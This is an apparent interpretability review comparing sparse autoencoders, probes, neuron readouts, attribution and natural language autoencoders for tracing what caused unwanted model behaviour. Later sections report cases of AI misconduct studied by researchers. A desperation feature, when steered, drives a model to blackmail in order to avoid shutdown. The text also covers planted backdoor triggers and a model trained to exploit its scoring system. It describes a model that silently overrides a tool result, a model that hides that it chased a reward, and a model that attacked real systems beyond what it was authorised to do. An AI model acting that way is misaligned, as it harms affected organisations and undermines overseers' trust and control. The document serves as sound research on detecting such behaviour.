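Ronge and colleagues looked for problem cases and did not estimate what share of labels would fail. They also found features that behaved as labelled, including one for grief and regret and one for phrases like "would have". They used fairly small dictionaries, with about 32,000 features per layer. The study is a good reason to test a label on a few sentences of one's own before relying on it.

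They reached a similar conclusion about steering, which people often use to check labels. It worked well in some cases, such as when subtracting the "coff" feature made the model write "casket" rather than "coffin", which confirmed what the feature responds to. In other cases the result depended heavily on the steering strength. Adding a tennis feature to the prompt "My favorite sport is" changed the answer from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis at a strength of 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and damaged grammar at 8.

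These examples show only one output per setting, so chance may explain some of the odd answers. But other work also finds SAEs weak at steering. *Methodological disaster zone* cites a finding that they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling models and detecting concepts. If the shop's developer adds a contempt feature at the wrong strength, she may see no contempt and discard a correct lead.

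Ronge and colleagues would focus less on what a feature represents and more on the effects of changing it, just as doctors can rely on trials of a drug without knowing everything it does in the body. OpenAI's ranking of features by their effect on the output follows the same principle.

### A second training run

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same model can produce a different dictionary. In the suspicion example, one run might produce separate features for hostility and wariness, while another produces only the combined feature. A heat map from the first dictionary could highlight "guard" as hostile, while one from the second could leave it blank. A developer with only one dictionary might mistake an effect of the random start for a fact about the model.

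More generally, researchers can't assume that a plausible explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper says that SAEs, probes and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

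The most direct precaution against unstable dictionaries is to train two and trust only the words highlighted by both. This doubles the amount of training, and both dictionaries can still be wrong in the same way. A linear probe is more stable because the usual training method has a single best solution for a given set of examples, though the probe can still change if the examples do.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

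Defenders of SAEs mainly reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Training a probe, by contrast, requires researchers to have a concept in mind first.

DeepMind's project gives some evidence that learned features can help find flaws in a dataset. While looking for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, because the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have appeared to work very well just by detecting questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so part of the probes' success was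 due to the SAE.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also used SAEs to find accidental patterns and poor-quality data, then got similar results with simpler methods. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method is to run a probe over ordinary text and read the passages that score highest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a good alternative.

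The shop's developer could do something similar without naming a concept. She could label 200 questions by whether the reply was rude, train a probe on those labels, and read the passages that score highest. If most of them are about refund fraud, she has a possible cause to investigate. However, a probe combines everything that distinguishes the two groups into a single direction. If suspicion causes half of the rude replies and impatience causes the other half, the passages may be confusing, whereas an SAE could list the two concepts separately.

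Defenders can also reply that an imperfect feature can still suggest an experiment. If a misleading highlight sends the developer to the wrong sentence, she wastes one edit and 30 replies. This seems right as long as she uses highlights only to decide what to test first. It doesn't justify skipping a sentence that has no highlights, because reconstruction error, absorption and poor sensitivity can all leave important words unhighlighted.

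In December 2025, DeepMind's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the aim of completely reverse-engineering models and deciding to judge its work by measurable tasks related to safety. It had spent 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given number of active features, but in hindsight this taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when they fail. One reader objected that demanding early results discourages the curiosity behind major scientific advances.

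Under this advice, the shop would edit the prompt first, since an SAE is unlikely to save much of the work of deleting five sentences one at a time. Smith and colleagues still recommend keeping SAEs available for exploring failures that nobody understands. A long prompt with a fault that edits have not explained is closer to that situation.

### Using the model's own neurons

In late 2026, several researchers proposed avoiding the second network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a model's neurons are mostly understandable as they are. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing of concepts to weak tools and fixable flaws in the design of early networks.

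Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. This counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate cases. The figures are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata thinks that neurons often expand from one meaning to related ones. One that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

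Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated contexts. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or less. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

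Using neurons instead of learned features would avoid some of the faults described above. Neurons are part of the model, so there are no separate dictionaries to give conflicting results, and neuron activations contain no reconstruction error. Readings from different layers would also be easier to compare. Ronge and colleagues found three learned features in different layers, all labelled "references to coffee", that behaved differently both as readouts and in steering.

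Bad labels would remain a problem. The automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it is based on the texts that activate the neuron. Information about the demand for bluntness would still collect on full stops and the marker before the reply. Attention heads have no neurons of this kind, so she would need another way to describe what they move between words.

The number of neurons could be a bigger obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks, or experts, of one Qwen model increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a few strongly active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number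 of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token, and the largest about 286,000.

At that rate, the shop's 50-token prompt would produce about 14 million neuron readings, compared with up to 15,000 from an SAE like Templeton and colleagues'. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neurons, because they preserve nearly all of the model's predictions and the SAE's features don't. The developer also needs only the neurons that made the insult more likely, which she could find by attribution. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

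Most of this evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of it should carry over to large companies' private models, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check. testingthewaters also points out that people wanted interpretability to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe on the prompts that cause unwanted behaviour.

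### Results that would change minds

Comparing the methods on the same prompts could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would collect unwanted replies whose causes they had already established by editing the prompts, including some causes that surprised them. An SAE, a probe trained on good and bad outcomes, a set of neurons, and a language model that had only read the prompt would each rank the sentences in every prompt by how likely they were to be the cause. Researchers would then test the sentences in each method's order and count the edits needed to reach the known cause.

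Sceptics should reconsider if SAEs found the surprising causes with clearly fewer edits than the other methods, on behaviours the SAE's developers had not chosen. Smith and colleagues say they could imagine returning to the subject if someone made significant progress on its core problems. Defenders should reconsider if the probe or the language model found the same surprising causes just as quickly, because they claim that the advantage of SAEs is discovery.

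For neurons, the most useful next step is an independent test of Cammarata's 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to run. If the labellers agree with the estimate but the neurons' rankings still need as many edits as the SAE's, then unclear features were probably not the main obstacle to finding the words that caused the behaviour.

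## Whether a feature is active on the words that caused the behaviour

Even with a dictionary of clear, stable features, the bicycle shop's developer could rewrite the wrong sentence if she assumes that a word helped cause the rude reply because a feature is strongly active on it. The feature may have no effect on the reply, it may respond to particular wording rather than the concept in its label, or its information may have come from other words.

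### Two features for "green"

In an informal update in May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described asking a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two transcoder features were active on the same token of the prompt and looked almost identical. Both were most active on text about green, mostly in computer code, and both made words for green more likely. When the researchers suppressed one, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

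The two features differ in which later features they influence. The researchers ranked these later features by connection strength, weighted by how often each is active together with the earlier feature. The feature with no effect mainly connects to features for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. The other connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the feature connected to hex codes changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

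So the same feature can affect the reply to one question and not another. This is a problem for the shop because the readings on the system prompt are the same for every customer. A distrust feature on "guard" might affect replies about refunds but not replies about inner tubes, and the developer would see the same highlight in both cases.

To find out whether downstream connections help in general, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and converted the right feature's place into a score:

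$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{place} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means that Opus always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts on which each feature was most active, it scored 0.457. This is close to guessing, although people usually label features from these texts. Adding the output words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, and adding the downstream features as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of four, going from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average place of about 2.4 to about 2.1. With only 10 groups, this modest improvement is uncertain.

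The same update applies the method to an alignment test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation. One had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Only the first made Haiku blackmail when strengthened. As in the study of refusals, this shows only that the feature can cause the behaviour, because Haiku did not blackmail without steering.

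### Why more readings don't settle the question

Suppose that a distrust feature and a refund-fraud feature are equally strong on every prompt the developer has collected. The insult's log-probability rises by 1 for each unit of distrust and doesn't depend on the refund-fraud feature. If she fits a line that predicts this log-probability from the refund-fraud feature, the slope will be 1, even though removing that feature wouldn't change the log-probability. Collecting more prompts of the same kind won't show which feature causes the insult, because the two features always change together.

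Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If removing a feature changes the activation in a direction along which activations on the observed prompts never vary, then without further assumptions about the model, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This applies to correlations, probe weights and every other statistic calculated only from activations and outputs. A gradient avoids the problem because it measures how the model would respond to the change.

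They also found that when removing a feature had any effect, a linear fit to its activity predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases, far less often than gradients did. The comparison counts a prediction of no effect as wrong, which disadvantages the fit because it used only the last token.

A feature can also be very selective without being necessary. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 predicts which of two people a sentence should name next. Some SAE features were much more active for one name than for the others. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73 for the right name. But with 15 such features removed at once, the model still predicted the right name on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). When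 Munigety reworded the prompts, the features stayed active but had much weaker effects.

This is a small study of one old model, but a larger comparison had similar results. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tested directions for concepts chosen in advance, on 15 tasks and ten models. Directions based on activations were best at detecting a concept, while those based on gradients were best at changing the model's output. If the developer builds a hostility direction from activations because it detects hostile text well, that direction may therefore be a poor choice for finding out what made the reply hostile.

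### Features that respond to the wording

A feature labelled "hostility" may really respond to a few words that often appear in hostile text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted a few into web text that contained no reasoning.

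This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features in every combination. The upper figure includes weak effects, and each feature's result came from whichever method of insertion worked best. In the 14 combinations with the most detailed results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning their average activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

They then examined 248 of the features that inserted tokens had not activated. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to write ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrase reasoning so that the feature became inactive. All 248 features failed this test. Some activated on openings such as "Let's break down", and others on academic phrases such as "We are given". But the test was strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result shows that none of these features detects reasoning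 in general, but it doesn't show how often they would mislead someone on normal prompts.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty encourages this problem. Suppose an activation on reasoning text contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1. The reasoning takes many forms, so its signal is spread over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 in each. The squared strengths of these directions add up to $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, the same as for the cue. If all the directions are at right angles, the penalty reduces every strength by a fixed amount and sets any strength below that amount to zero. With a reduction of 0.2, the cue's strength falls to 0.8 and the other 100 fall to zero. The resulting feature detects "wait", although the reasoning contributed just as much to the activation.

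Hostility also takes many forms, so a feature labelled "hostility" could be detecting only the word "blunt". The developer can test this in one pass by putting the word in a harmless sentence, such as "The blunt scissors are in the top drawer". If the feature is equally strong there, its label is wrong. "Blunt" could still have caused the rude reply, because a feature that detects only the word can highlight the right word by accident. But she could no longer explain the result by saying that the model had represented hostility there.

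### Features on a later word

Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the distrust feature could be active on the full stop after "guard" in one layer and on the marker before the reply in another. It may never be active on "guard" itself.

Tigges and colleagues compared the influence of words with that of the punctuation after them. They used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and a Pythia model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. The researchers replaced the information that attention heads copy from certain tokens with information from a story with the opposite preferences. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38% when done only at the words before the commas, by 37% when done only at the commas, and by 75% when done at both. They kept the attention weights fixed, since otherwise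 the model could have attended less to the altered commas.

The punctuation mattered more when other text came between the preference and the answer. The researchers inserted irrelevant tokens after each full stop and compared the effect of replacing the full stops with that of replacing the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
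| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

In the shop's prompt, more than 22 tokens, including the customer's question, separate "stay on your guard" from the reply. If the shop's model behaves similarly, the full stop could matter as much as the phrase. The evidence comes from one task on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, so the exact distances may differ for other tasks and models.

Sometimes no single token carries the information. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images, replacing the activation on one token at a time, at each layer, with an activation from another example. Around layer 20, replacing the activation on the word that names a shape transferred an intermediate result, which the paper calls a pointer, in 36% of cases. A few layers later, replacing the activation on the colon near the end transferred it in up to 79%. Between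 those two tokens, no single replacement changed the answer, so the information seems to have been spread over several tokens. A developer who replaced activations one token at a time would find no effect in that stretch of text, even though the model was using it.

Changing a feature only on the tokens where it is active may miss part of its influence. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) chose toxicity features by their activity on a list of profane and derogatory words. Removing these features reduced toxic output only moderately in GPT-2 and a small Gemma model. They also tried subtracting the features, either from just the tokens where the features were active or from every token in the input whenever any token activated them. Subtracting from every token worked better in GPT-2 and in one of the two Gemma layers, but worse in the other. This is only weak evidence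 that the tokens without active features mattered, because subtracting a feature from every token is also a larger change to the model.

### Planting a cause

When researchers deliberately train a trigger into a model, they know which words cause the behaviour. The Gaperon models, which *LLM Forensics* studied, learned during pretraining to switch to French after the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced how this trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter version, which splits the three words into nine tokens.

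The researchers replaced the nine tokens with noise, which stopped the switch to French. They then restored the original activation on the last token only, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Very little returned in the first few layers, but most of it did after about layer 7, so by then the model had gathered the information behind the switch onto the last token. A feature active on that token in a middle layer would therefore highlight the end of "Magnificat" and might not highlight the other two words.

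A probe for French would have missed the trigger. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the last token as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though corrupting that token in any of these layers stopped the model from switching languages. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model carries the signal in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but note that this is hard to confirm because ordinary French has no stable direction in those layers.

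SAE features can detect the trigger on that token, but many of them don't affect the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* trained SAEs on layer 15 at three places: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward layer, and the residual stream. When the training data included extra examples of the trigger, the SAEs at all three places had features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests perfectly or almost perfectly. In one SAE for the attention output, removing such features had no effect on how often the model switched to French. In one SAE for the residual stream, removing the selected features reduced the rate from 82% to 3%.

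Even features with high attribution scores did not always cause the behaviour. In the last layer, some features ranked high by gradient as causes of the switch to French, but removing them raised the rate of switching from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. The paper concludes that these features reflect the output language after it has already been determined.

The SAEs in this experiment had a considerable advantage because their training data included the trigger. When the researchers removed it from the training data, some features still detected triggered prompts well. But in the layer-15 SAEs whose features were best at producing French or German, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction by itself stopped most or all of the language switching, so the researchers couldn't test whether removing those features would have stopped it. A developer looking for an unknown cause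 would also be working with SAEs trained without the trigger.

### Finding the planted words

*LLM Forensics* read features only on the last token of the trigger, whose location the researchers already knew. It therefore shows whether features can detect a planted cause, but not whether someone could use them to find the words responsible in a long prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on methods that don't use features. They hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in documents averaging more than 10,000 words. Each method had to find the 100-word passages that contained it. The table shows the share of the passages each method picked that were correct, for three collections of documents:

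| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Deleting one passage at a time | 17% | 21% | 19% |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| Shapley values | 68% | 71% | 79% |
| ContextCite | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Testing each passage alone | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues' search | 94% | 96% | 98% |

Deleting one passage at a time did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each deletion. Testing each passage alone did well because one copy was enough to change the answer. That method would probably have failed if the instruction had needed two separate sentences to work. The gradient scores used only the size of each token's gradient, so integrated gradients might have done better.

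*MetaBackdoor* (2026) gives an example in favour of integrated gradients. One classifier had learned to choose a particular category whenever a text began with "cf", and the method's scores were concentrated on "cf". A second classifier had learned to do so whenever a text exceeded a certain length. The scores covered the words around and after the point where the text reached that length, but the particular words didn't matter, so a developer would learn nothing by rewording them. The paper presents both cases only as illustrations and doesn't measure how often the method finds the trigger.

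No published study seems to have measured how often features rank planted words first. The closest evidence is the test in which DePass identified better tokens to mask than probes did, but that test didn't use learned features or a planted phrase.

To run the missing test, researchers need a way to turn feature scores into word scores. They could simply use the highest reading on each word, or trace the important features back to the prompt. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) describes a way to do the tracing with gradients. In its simplest form, the score of one number $x_k$ in a token's embedding is

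$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}$$

where $\psi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ for the output and $a_i$ is the feature's strength. If the distrust feature on the full stop has an importance of 2, and a number in the embedding of "guard" changes that feature at a rate of 0.5, the number gets a score of 1 from this feature. This can give credit to "guard" even if the feature is never active there. It also has the usual weakness of gradients, since it can miss a word whose effect is saturated.

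A good test would use the same prompts on several models, each trained to misbehave in response to something different in the prompt. Researchers could write 200 system prompts of ten ordinary sentences each and train two copies of a model, one to become hostile when the prompt mentions opening hours and the other when it mentions delivery times. Each prompt would mention both and include a sentence like "Never insult a customer", which is about hostility but doesn't cause it. The researchers would confirm that deleting the sentence that triggers each model stops its hostility, then use every method to rank the sentences by how likely they are to be the cause.

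Random guessing would put the right sentence first 10% of the time. With 200 prompts, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so moderate differences between methods would be clear. A method that highlights the same sentence for both copies would be responding to the text of the prompt, not to what caused the hostility. The features should come from an SAE trained before the researchers planted the causes, since a developer won't have one trained on the problem she is investigating. Some prompts should include the cause twice, which deletion handles poorly, and some should put it far from the reply, which feature readouts may handle poorly.

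If features ranked the planted sentence first nearly as often as deletion did, a highlight would be good evidence by itself that the highlighted words caused the behaviour. If features did no better than gradients, or usually ranked the sentence about insults first, developers should treat highlights only as suggestions.

### Checking a highlighted word

Until somebody runs that test, the developer has to check each highlight. Suppose the distrust feature is active on the full stop after "guard", and the model gives hostile replies 40% of the time. She can proceed as follows:

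1. Remove the feature on that full stop only, and count the hostile replies. As a control, remove an unrelated feature of similar strength from the same token.
2. Restore the feature and replace "stay on your guard" with neutral words of about the same length. Run the model once to see whether the feature is still active, then count the hostile replies again.
3. Keep the neutral words, but add the distrust feature to the full stop at its original strength, and count once more.

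In the first step, she should subtract only the feature's contribution from the activation. If she replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction might stop the hostility by itself, as it stopped the language switching in *LLM Forensics*. A small effect at this step doesn't rule out the words as the cause, because the model may have copied their influence to other tokens before this layer, or another feature may carry the same information. Removing the feature from every later token as well would catch some of these cases.

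The second step gives four possible results:

| After replacing the words | Hostility falls | Hostility stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is gone | The words caused hostility, perhaps through this feature | The feature was active but had little effect |
| The feature is still active | The words caused hostility in some other way | Other words activate the feature |

The third step tests the "perhaps" in the top left. Suppose replacing the words reduces hostile replies from 40% to 10%, and adding the feature back on that full stop raises them to 30%. The feature alone would be enough to restore 20 of the 30 percentage points. With 200 replies to each version, the standard error of each difference is about 4 points, so this would be a clear result. If the rate stayed at 10%, the developer would have found the right words but would not know why they made the model hostile.

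Failure in the third step is weaker evidence than success. In *LLM Forensics*, removing the selected features from one layer reduced the rate at which the model switched to German from 92% to zero. Adding any one of them to the same layer on ordinary prompts almost never produced German, possibly because the model had seen little German in training. A feature can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

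If the feature is still active after she replaces the words, the developer can delete the earlier sentences one at a time and check the feature again after each deletion. Each check takes one forward pass, and the model doesn't need to generate a reply. If the feature is no longer active after she deletes "Many customers lie about damage to get refunds", she can rewrite and test that sentence next.

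## What readouts have added in real investigations

Anthropic has published several investigations in which its researchers read a model's internals to explain unwanted behaviour, then checked the explanation another way. They relied heavily on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences instead of listing features. The researchers also had the model's weights and training data, so these cases show what a readout can add under much better conditions than the bicycle shop's developer has.

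### Turning an activation into a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token's embedding. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

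$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbaliser's description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore take snippets of text that stop at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They train both copies on these guesses. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions more highly the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. The reconstructor improves at the same time. An NLA typically accounts for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the guesses, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

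In the shop's prompt, a description of the full stop after "guard" might mention a shopkeeper who expects customers to lie, which is more specific than a feature labelled "distrust". But like a feature, the description wouldn't show which earlier words the information came from. There would also be a lot to read, because a description of about 500 tokens for each of the prompt's 50 tokens comes to about 25,000 tokens.

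### Descriptions that are partly made up

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often confabulate, meaning that their descriptions contain false claims about the text. For example, an NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. With the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

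The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur on several neighbouring tokens, since these were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no such check for claims that the model suspects or is planning something, and investigators usually care more about those.

In 2026, other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the initial guesses. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions for making the guesses. For one NLA, they told Claude to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA accounted for 68% of the variance in the activations, almost as much as the 70% for an NLA that started from ordinary guesses. But only 0.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary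 NLA. Reinforcement learning had reduced the ordinary NLA's accuracy from 21%.

One possible reason is that the false guesses still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor may need little else. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each guess, which covers the last token, reached 67%.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence to every guess, saying that Carthage must be destroyed, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's version. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes correct claims far more often than the ones in this experiment did, even though it reconstructs activations less well, at 61%. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that the descriptions are true, and investigators have to test each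 description separately.

### English prompts and Russian answers

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. For one prompt that got a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian on tokens before "vodka", the word most people would suspect as the cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

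"Vodka" can't have affected the activations on earlier tokens, but it could still have contributed to the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by replacing "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. So the word wasn't necessary for the Russian reply, although one swap can't show whether it made that reply more likely.

The NLA might also have been mentioning a foreign language at random. To check, the researchers looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

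Because the language often appeared before any plausible clue in the prompt, the researchers suspected the training data. They guessed that some examples paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. They later found training data of this kind.

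The usual definition of a cause compares two prompts and keeps the model fixed. Here it is more useful to keep the prompt fixed and compare two models:

$$\text{effect of the training data} = P(B \mid \text{prompt}, M) - P(B \mid \text{prompt}, M')$$

$M$ is the actual model, and $M'$ is the same model trained without the faulty examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $M$ answers in Russian 60% of the time when the prompt contains "vodka" and 55% when it contains "champagne" instead, and that $M'$ never does. Changing the word then lowers the rate by 5 percentage points, while removing the faulty examples lowers it by 60. The word would at most trigger a fault that came from the training data. Rewriting prompts would fix them one at a time and leave the fault in the model.

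Retraining the model without the faulty examples would measure this effect directly. Finding the examples is still strong evidence, because the researchers had predicted what they would look like. The researchers did not show that any particular words in the prompt caused the reply. Something in the prompt presumably led the model towards Russian rather than Korean, but they didn't need to know what it was to repair the training data.

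The readout directed attention away from the obvious word and towards the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what they could have tested for with a method that requires choosing concepts in advance. An SAE might have done as well if it had a feature for Russian speakers, since that feature would also have been active before "vodka".

In another test, however, SAEs did much worse than NLAs. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the things the model had learned to add, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that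 idea most often on the marker before the assistant's reply. But the NLA didn't help the agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

### A tool result the model ignored

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to work out a simple sum using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

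The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the number and had not planned to mislead the user.

An NLA describes one activation at a time, so it can't show which earlier token the model drew on. The researchers used an attribution graph to find that out. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original sum, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. The model attended to both when it answered, but more strongly to its own earlier calculation.

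The graph traces 491 back to the user's sum, which supports the NLA's account of where the number came from. It explains much less about why the model didn't mention the conflict, which is more worrying. The system prompt contained a statement that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also an instruction to report results accurately. Rerunning the test without the statement about hidden outputs would show whether it encouraged the omission. Another test would be to use a sum too hard for the model to do without a tool. If the NLA's account is right, the model should then report the tool's answer.

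### Words that researchers had planted

In a small experiment by the same team, particular words did cause the behaviour. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

The NLA's descriptions referred to the reward, most strongly at the closing bracket at the end of the line. The researchers edited the descriptions of that bracket so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations at that bracket only. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

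This connects the words to the model's behaviour through a readout, as the shop's developer would like to do. But the researchers had already identified the cause by deleting the line, which they had written themselves. The NLA added a plausible account of what the model had inferred from the line. The effect also depended on the size of the reward and didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

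### Four ways of investigating Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated.

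At first, the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdraws that conclusion, because it rested only on what the models had written about their beliefs. The new assessment combined four methods:

| Method | What the team did | Main weakness |
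|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read what the model wrote before each action | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
| Asking questions | Stopped the transcript and asked the model about its situation | Small changes in wording change the answers |
| Reading activations | Used NLAs, and a tool that scores an activation for single words | NLAs confabulate, and single words are hard to interpret |
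| Resampling edited transcripts | Changed part of the transcript and let the model continue, many times | The edits and simulated tool results may be unrealistic |

The context appears to have strongly affected whether the model treated tool outputs as real. The team showed each tool output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated an output as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

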